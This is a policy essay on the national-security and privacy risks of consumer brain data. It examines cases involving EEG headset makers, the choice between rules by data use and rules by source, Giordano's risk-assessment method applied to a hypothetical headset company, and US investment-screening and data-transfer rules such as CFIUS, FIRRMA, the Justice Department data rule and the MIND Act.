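- **Emotiv.** In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled that this San Francisco company had failed to protect the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought its EEG headset. José M. Muñoz describes the case in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). Girardi had a free licence, which gave him no access to his own recordings, while the company could keep them and share them for purposes he had never specifically approved.
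- **Interaxon.** The maker of the Muse headband reportedly trained AI on users' brain waves after removing their identities, and changed its privacy policy when journalists asked about it, according to Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* puts the amount of EEG data at tens of millions of hours.
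- **BrainCo.** The company told Hunterbrook Media that its application purges EEG data after each use. Its privacy policy lists EEG data among the information it collects, and Riccardo Ceccarelli, whose firm trains athletes with the headbands, said that their data goes to the cloud. BrainCo's founder, Bicheng Han, told an interviewer in 2019 that it had gathered a "massive amount" of brain data, including from students.

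Of the three, only BrainCo is clearly linked to Giordano and colleagues' argument, because Hunterbrook's reporters say that Chinese law requires companies to share data with the Communist Party. That would allow the Party to obtain the recordings, but it is not evidence that the Party has done so. Han also had a commercial reason to boast, and a former executive told the reporters that BrainCo wasn't collecting much data.

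### What the recordings reveal

The importance of these collections depends on what an analyst can learn from them. Pauzauskie (2024) counted at least 30 unregulated consumer devices, mostly headsets and headbands, that record medical-grade EEG or something similar. But the BrainCo executive called the idea of getting meaningful brain waves from such sensors "pseudoscience-y". Medical EEG uses dozens of electrodes, while a consumer headband has only a few, and each one picks up its signal through the skull. Two neuroscientists told Hunterbrook that this was like listening from outside a stadium, where you can hear the crowd cheer but can't follow a conversation.

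Companies already sell products that measure brain activity, including glasses that darken when the wearer seems distracted and headbands that offer exercises for calm and focus. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes an October 2026 study of 16 neurotechnology firms by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The firms treat "inferred data" as a separate category, which can include an AI model's conclusions about a person's emotions. These conclusions may be wrong, but an employer or a court might still rely on them. In October 2026 a senior UN official presented a report to the General Assembly warning that recordings from gaming or wellness devices could be used as evidence in court, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026).

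Laboratory equipment reveals much more. Recorded Future's 2026 assessment cites Meta's progress on an AI model that predicts what people are typing from magnetic scans of their brains. The method requires a volunteer to type while sitting in a scanner, so nobody could use it to read the thoughts of someone who sleeps in a Muse headband.

Old brain recordings may reveal more as analysis improves. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, told Hunterbrook that AI can now find information in what researchers used to dismiss as noise, including in raw recordings made years ago. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), which Farahany co-wrote, describes AI systems that learn from large sets of brain recordings and then adapt to many different tasks. In September 2026 the staff of the US biotechnology commission likewise treated brain data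 as training material for AI. A model that has learned what thousands of brains have in common comes closer than anything so far to the standard of normality that worries Giordano and his colleagues.

Such models also make it harder to keep the value of brain data inside a country. In the 2019 interview, Han said that EEG data could not cross borders but that models trained on it could. The statement no longer appears in the online article. If he was right, a company could export most of what makes the recordings useful without exporting the recordings themselves.

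### Governing data by use or by source

Lawmakers who want to protect brain data must first define it, and many do so by its source. Connecticut's law, most of which took effect in July 2026, covers information generated by measuring the central nervous system, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* explains. Other states also cover the nerves in the rest of the body. A wristband that reads electrical signals from the muscles may therefore be covered in one state but not another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) finds that the status of smartwatches and earbuds is also often unsettled.

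Muñoz argues in The Transmitter that the law should instead govern what people do with neurodata. He thinks this would protect the people it comes from without obstructing basic research. In the Chilean case, for example, Girardi complained that a company kept his recordings and could share them for purposes he hadn't approved. His complaint would have been just as serious if the headset had tracked his eyes. A neuroscientist who used the same recordings to study sleep, with his consent, would have done him no harm. Muñoz contributed to a legal brief supporting Girardi.

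The privacy scholar Daniel Solove gives another reason to look beyond the source of the data. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), he calls protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data, such as heart rate, facial expression and eye movements. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in *Beyond neural data*, also want protection against inferences about people's minds and health, whatever technology produces them. Thomas Oxley runs the brain-implant company Synchron, which would benefit if the law did not single out implants, but the argument is sound despite this interest.

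Rules about use are harder to enforce because a regulator can more easily see that a company sells EEG headbands than what it does with the recordings. The 16 firms in the OECD's study reported dealings with medical-device regulators, but almost none reported any with data protection authorities. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns to protect brain data, would treat neural data and inferences from it as sensitive from the start. That would give regulators something to check before any harm occurs.

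Muñoz's proposal fits part of what Giordano and his co-authors want. NINA is partly a rule about use, since it is meant to stop employers from rejecting people because of neurological information. The authors' reason for calling brain data special is also about use, because a standard of normality harms people only when somebody applies it to them. But a foreign intelligence service that alters a candidate's file will ignore any rule about permitted uses. To guard against that, Maria needs a hospital that controls who can open her file and keeps a copy that nobody can change. Her heart trace and prescriptions need the same protection.

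## The measures they proposed and what governments have done

A hospital that guards Maria's file still can't stop a foreign fund from buying a stake in a company that holds thousands of people's brain recordings. For such problems, DeFranco, Rhemann and Giordano propose a method of assessing and reducing risk. Georgetown University says that economists, scientists and security officials could all use it. Giordano and the philosopher John Shook described each stage of a "risk assessment and mitigation approach" in *Toward a New Neuroethics in a Multipolar and Multicultural World*, published in global-e in 2020. Its questions come largely from a 2017 paper by Giordano, and many of them are better suited to decisions in a clinic than to a share purchase.

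### The steps of the assessment

Giordano had earlier used a shorter list of three primary and three derivative questions, beginning with what a given technology can actually do. The fuller version has three stages:

1. Assessors describe the technology. They ask what it can do and at what risk, why anyone wants to use it, who will receive it, when, where, and how to pay for fair access and later care.
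2. They put the answers in context. They consider how well the technology does its intended job, the consequences of the research, the effect on people's sense of who they are, the social setting, continuity of care, and consent.
3. They look for a fair balance among six priorities: personal liberty, public health, fair and economical distribution, the needs of vulnerable people, a just legal system, and public understanding of sound science.

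Shook and Giordano want brain researchers, inventors and ethicists to do this work together and turn the results into practical guidelines. They think countries with different values are more likely to agree if the discussion opens with questions instead of accusations.

Giordano (2020) outlined a separate "preparedness process" for security planners in *Big Data and Big Implications for Bio-cybersecurity*, slides he presented that August at a webinar sponsored by a Defense Department information centre. Planners start from a particular event, work out what dangers could follow, and prepare ways to prevent them, respond to them and limit the harm. An essay in Defence iQ suggests forecasting over three periods: up to five years for what is probable, six to 15 for what is possible, and 16 to 30 for what might eventually happen.

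### A stake in a headset maker

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company in Boston, sells EEG headbands that track sleep. It has 400,000 American users and stores their recordings under their names. A fund in Shanghai, with a provincial government among its backers, offers $30 million for 15% of the shares, a seat on the board and access to unpublished engineering data. The first stage of the assessment might go like this:

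| Question | Answer for Larkfield |
|---|---|
| What can it do, and at what risk? | It estimates sleep stages from a few electrodes. The main danger is a leak of recordings. |
| Why use it? | Users want to sleep better, and the company wants data for training AI. |
| Who receives it? | Mostly healthy adults, including some soldiers and officials. |
| When? | Every night, without a doctor's advice. |
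| Where? | At home. |
| How will people pay for access and later care? | Users pay for the headband. Nobody pays for care if a reading alarms them. |

The most useful answer is that soldiers and officials are among the users, because the assessors then know whose recordings to protect first. In the second stage, one term of the deal depends on what users consented to. If they agreed only to let Larkfield analyse their sleep, the company should ask them again before it gives the fund any recordings.

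But none of the questions covers who owns the company or who is behind the fund, and national security isn't among the six priorities. The third stage also doesn't settle how to weigh priorities that conflict. The $30 million might pay for a cheaper headband, making distribution fairer, but the fund's involvement might threaten users' privacy. Shook and Giordano give no weights for comparing the two and no level of risk at which the assessors must say no, so two careful panels could reach opposite verdicts.

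The preparedness process fits the case better. The event is the sale, and the planners can list what might follow, such as the fund's director copying the recordings or the company gradually moving its engineers to China, as BrainCo reportedly did. They can then look for a remedy for each danger, such as denying the director access to the recordings or requiring the engineering work to stay in Boston. They still have to judge how likely each danger is.

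Giordano and DiEuliis also recommend watching for "commercial veiling", the use of business secrecy to hide dual-use work. In this case, watching for it would mean finding out what else the fund owns. Someone must have the power to demand answers and impose the remedies, and in the US that is mainly the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS).

### Investment screening and the missing export rule

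CFIUS gained the power to review deals like Larkfield's in 2018, two years before the article was published, so the article can't have prompted the change. Until then, the committee could review only purchases that gave a foreigner control of a company, as Paine, Townsend and Xu explain in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (2025). The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) let it also review minority stakes that give the investor a board seat, unpublished technical information, or a say in decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data.

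FIRRMA covers the kind of rights the fund wants, a board seat and access to engineering data, but it is less clear whether it covers a company like Larkfield. Under CFIUS's regulations, health data generally counts as sensitive if a company holds identifiable records on more than a million people, aims to do so, or tailors its products to military or security agencies. Larkfield has 400,000 users and might qualify only because it promises investors a million in its business plan. The number of people is a poor measure of danger, since the sleep records of a few hundred intelligence officers could be more useful to a rival state than those of a million teenagers.

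The other route to a review, through critical technology, depends on export controls. Since late 2020, the parties to a deal involving critical technology have generally had to notify CFIUS if the company would need a licence to export that technology to the investor's country. The Commerce Department identified brain-computer interfaces as a candidate for export controls in 2018 but has still not finalised a rule, according to Neurotech Reports. Without a rule, Larkfield's headband probably needs no licence, and the company and the fund could close the deal without telling CFIUS. The committee can investigate unreported deals only if it finds out about them.

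Giordano and DiEuliis noticed part of this gap in 2021, when they complained that export safeguards for dual-use goods left out devices that affect the nervous system. They did not connect it with investment. *Biotech may have side-stepped CFIUS' worst case scenario*, an article in the trade publication BioCentury, makes that connection for biotechnology as a whole. It reports that most foreign investments in American biotech companies will escape scrutiny because the government has failed to define "emerging" technology. Finishing the rule on BCIs would therefore do more for the aims of Giordano and his colleagues than a new assessment method, although a broad rule could cover cheap headbands along with advanced implants.

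Separate controls apply to American investment in China. President Biden ordered them in August 2023, and they took effect in January 2025. They initially covered semiconductors, quantum technology and some AI systems, so an American fund could still invest in a Chinese headset maker unless the company also worked in one of those fields.

Other governments have set different rules. Paine and colleagues count 37 countries that have adopted investment screening rules since 1995. Germany lowered its threshold for high-tech companies to 20% of voting rights in 2021, which would not cover a 15% stake. Canada can review investments of any size on security grounds, and Britain can reopen a deal up to five years after it closes. Walters reports in *US-Japan Cooperation in a Changing Investment Environment* that Japan passed a law in May 2026 extending its reviews to holding companies and indirect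 investors. That change matters for a case like Larkfield's, where the provincial government invests through a fund and never appears as the buyer.

### What screening costs

The main objection to these measures is that young companies need the money. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's lobby, calls foreign investment a critical source of capital. It argues that blocking this investment would push research abroad and help competitors such as China, and asks for restrictions "narrowly tailored" to national security (BIO 2022). BIO's members have an obvious interest because they receive the investment, but Paine and colleagues raise similar concerns after reviewing research on FIRRMA. They conclude that restrictions reduce the supply of capital, disrupt the networks in which investors fund companies together, and may reduce innovation. The restrictions also hurt American venture firms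 and startups, including some they were not meant to affect.

The same review finds that the security worry is justified, because foreign investors do learn measurable amounts from the startups they fund. Paine and colleagues illustrate both the risk of foreign investment and the need for it with Kateeva, a company that MIT-trained scientists founded in 2008 to build printers for making OLED screens. American venture capitalists paid for its early work but were less willing to fund an expensive move into manufacturing. In 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display manufacturers that wanted the technology. A 2019 debt deal gave the Chinese investors more control, the founders and senior engineers began to leave, and manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China. Banning the 2016 investment might have kept the technology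 in the United States, but it might also have put Kateeva out of business three years sooner.

The review describes an economic model by Akcigit and colleagues that helps show when screening foreign investment is worthwhile. In the model, a foreign company that invests in a startup gets a share of the profits and learns how to catch up with the leaders. The further behind it is, the more it gains by learning and the more it wants to invest. That motive disappears as the two countries draw level. If China is already close to the United States in brain implants, as its early approval of one suggests, its companies have less to learn from buying into American implant makers, and screening those deals protects less know-how. The model doesn't cover buyers who want the users' recordings, which may be the greater risk for a company like Larkfield.

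Supporters of screening reply that it can attract investment. *How the United States Is Modernizing Investment Security for the AI Era*, from Meridian International Center, argues that clear, risk-based reviews reduce investors' uncertainty, especially if they can talk to CFIUS before filing. In *CFIUS and the "America First" Investment Policy*, Heifetz and Grotto (2025) describe a related idea behind the Trump administration's "America First Investment Policy" of early 2025, which they see as an effort to draw more capital from American allies. Predictable rules surely help investors who expect approval, such as a Canadian pension fund, but they do little for a startup whose only willing investor is in Shanghai.

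A better reply is that FIRRMA's treatment of a minority stake depends on the rights that come with it. Larkfield could offer the fund its 15% without the board seat, the engineering data or a say in decisions about recordings, and CFIUS generally couldn't review a purely passive stake. An investor who only wants a return may accept those terms, and a refusal would suggest that the investor wants something more. These terms wouldn't have saved Kateeva, whose investors were paying for the technology, so a government that blocks such investors should also help companies find money elsewhere. Paine and colleagues likewise discuss policies to complement screening, and a public fund for hardware startups would be an obvious candidate.

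### Rules for data

CFIUS reviews one deal at a time, but a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 covers data transfers more generally. It is the closest American measure to what Giordano and his co-authors wanted for biodata. The rule restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries, or companies tied to them, access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. For health data, the threshold is records on more than 10,000 people, a hundredth of the CFIUS threshold, and the rule applies even if the names have been removed.

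Larkfield's recordings would probably qualify as health data, so the company could not legally sell them to the fund. It could still sell the shares with a board seat, but only if it followed federal security requirements that prevent the fund from accessing usable recordings. The rule imposes the remedy that the preparedness process suggested, without requiring a panel to weigh liberty against cheaper headbands. It does not protect against a thief or an intruder who alters a record without taking it.

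The Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act), which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, is the main federal proposal specifically on brain data. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, a year to report on how to protect neural data, what existing law doesn't cover and what further powers the agency needs. Neurotech Reports dismisses the bill as "a study, not a rule", while CSIS reads it as also empowering the FTC to develop a framework for restricting companies that misuse the data. Even so, the bill would impose no new obligations on Larkfield on the day it became law.

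Its security provisions are thin. According to CSIS, the FTC would have to consult the White House science office and the FDA, while defence and intelligence agencies would be covered only by the phrase "any other relevant" agencies. One provision comes close to Giordano's concerns. It would have the science office write guidance on how federal agencies may collect and process neural data, which could affect the military's own collections. CSIS also reports fears that a broad definition of neural data could burden startups, and expects large technology companies to prefer rules based on the risk of harm.

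### Digital biosecurity

Giordano, DeFranco and DiEuliis wanted broader measures than rules on sales and privacy. In their Defence IQ essay, they say that digital biosecurity requires scientists from different fields to work together, a commitment from the whole government and preferably the whole nation, and a new international review of how states may use neurodata and other biological information in conflict. They also ask for a practical assessment of what neurodata can and cannot do. That would be a good first step, because they offer little evidence for some of the dangers.

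The idea closely resembles "cyberbiosecurity". In *Mapping the Cyberbiosecurity Enterprise*, Murch and DiEuliis (2019) use that term for weaknesses where biosecurity overlaps with the security of computers and the machines they control. DiEuliis has promoted both terms, and neither has an obvious advantage. But writers on cyberbiosecurity had already proposed more definite measures. In *The National Security Implications of Cyberbiosecurity*, George (2019) called for clear consequences for attackers, protection for legitimate data sharing, and voluntary standards that government and industry would write together. Larkfield could adopt a standard next month, but its engineers couldn't act on a call for scientific convergence.

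"Biosecurity-by-design" is more practical, at least in principle. *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, to which Giordano, DiEuliis and Shook contributed, proposed it for brain stimulators, together with early risk assessments by experts. The phrase implies that makers should build in protection from the start. Larkfield, for example, could analyse brain waves on the headband and send only a sleep score to its servers, so that it held much less data the Shanghai fund would want.

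American law already requires some of this for medical devices. Since 2023, companies seeking FDA approval for devices that connect to the internet have had to explain how they will find and fix security flaws. A headband sold for general wellness is usually exempt. *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (2026), which uses Singapore as a test case, argues that existing rules on cybersecurity, medical safety and data protection were not written to address hostile interference with brain signals. An implant could pass its safety tests and comply with privacy law, yet still be vulnerable to an attacker who feeds it false signals.

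International rules have changed least. Giordano and DiEuliis noted in 2021 that the biological and chemical weapons conventions restrict certain microbes, toxins and chemicals but don't specifically address neurotechnology or neurodata. OECD's *Responsible innovation* describes a shared framework for aligning neurotechnology with ethical principles and social needs, but the framework is only a recommendation, and governments face no penalties for ignoring it. Giordano was still writing about a "treaty gap" in biological weapons around the start of 2026.

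### A national effort

Giordano's August 2020 slides set out a "Four Thrust Strategy" for dealing with threatening technologies: increase awareness, quantify the threat, counter it, and prevent or delay an adversary's future effectiveness. He called for a "whole of nation" approach involving universities, research centres, national laboratories, industry, police, intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The strategy does not specify a leader or a budget.

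The slides also show how hard it is to quantify the threat. They include a prediction that China would have 50–53% of the market by 2025, but they don't define the market. According to Deloitte's regional breakdown, customers outside North America and Europe accounted for at most about a quarter of revenue in 2022, so Chinese companies would have needed very large sales abroad to reach half the market.

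In 2021, Giordano and DiEuliis proposed a more specific national effort, a US programme to coordinate government, universities and industry, defend against threats from brain science, and find weaknesses in competitors' work that the United States could exploit. They also proposed dedicated institutes for military brain research, so that universities with rules against such work would not have to take part. In a 2017 report that Giordano co-wrote, the dual-use task force of Europe's Human Brain Project had recommended keeping the project's results out of military and intelligence work. He and DiEuliis later warned that rivals could still use the published results in such work, while the United States and its NATO allies could not.

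The US government has moved towards a national effort on biotechnology but has paid less attention to the brain. In December 2025 Giordano commented on the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. According to a summary in INSS's *Strategic Insights*, he considers biotechnology increasingly important to national defence and says the act explicitly emphasises its growing role in military missions. He also recommended ways to involve the armed forces more closely.

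The act also restricts federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment and services from companies that the government lists as a concern. Giordano and colleagues' argument supports this kind of supply-chain measure, but the restriction deals with equipment for working on biological material, such as gene sequencers, and probably wouldn't cover a brain-sensing headband.

The Pentagon's six "critical technology areas" for research likewise include biomanufacturing and applied AI but not neurotechnology. Giordano wrote a two-part commentary on them. In September 2026 the biotechnology commission's staff were still asking for a national coordinating office, six years after Giordano called in his slides for the whole nation to take part.
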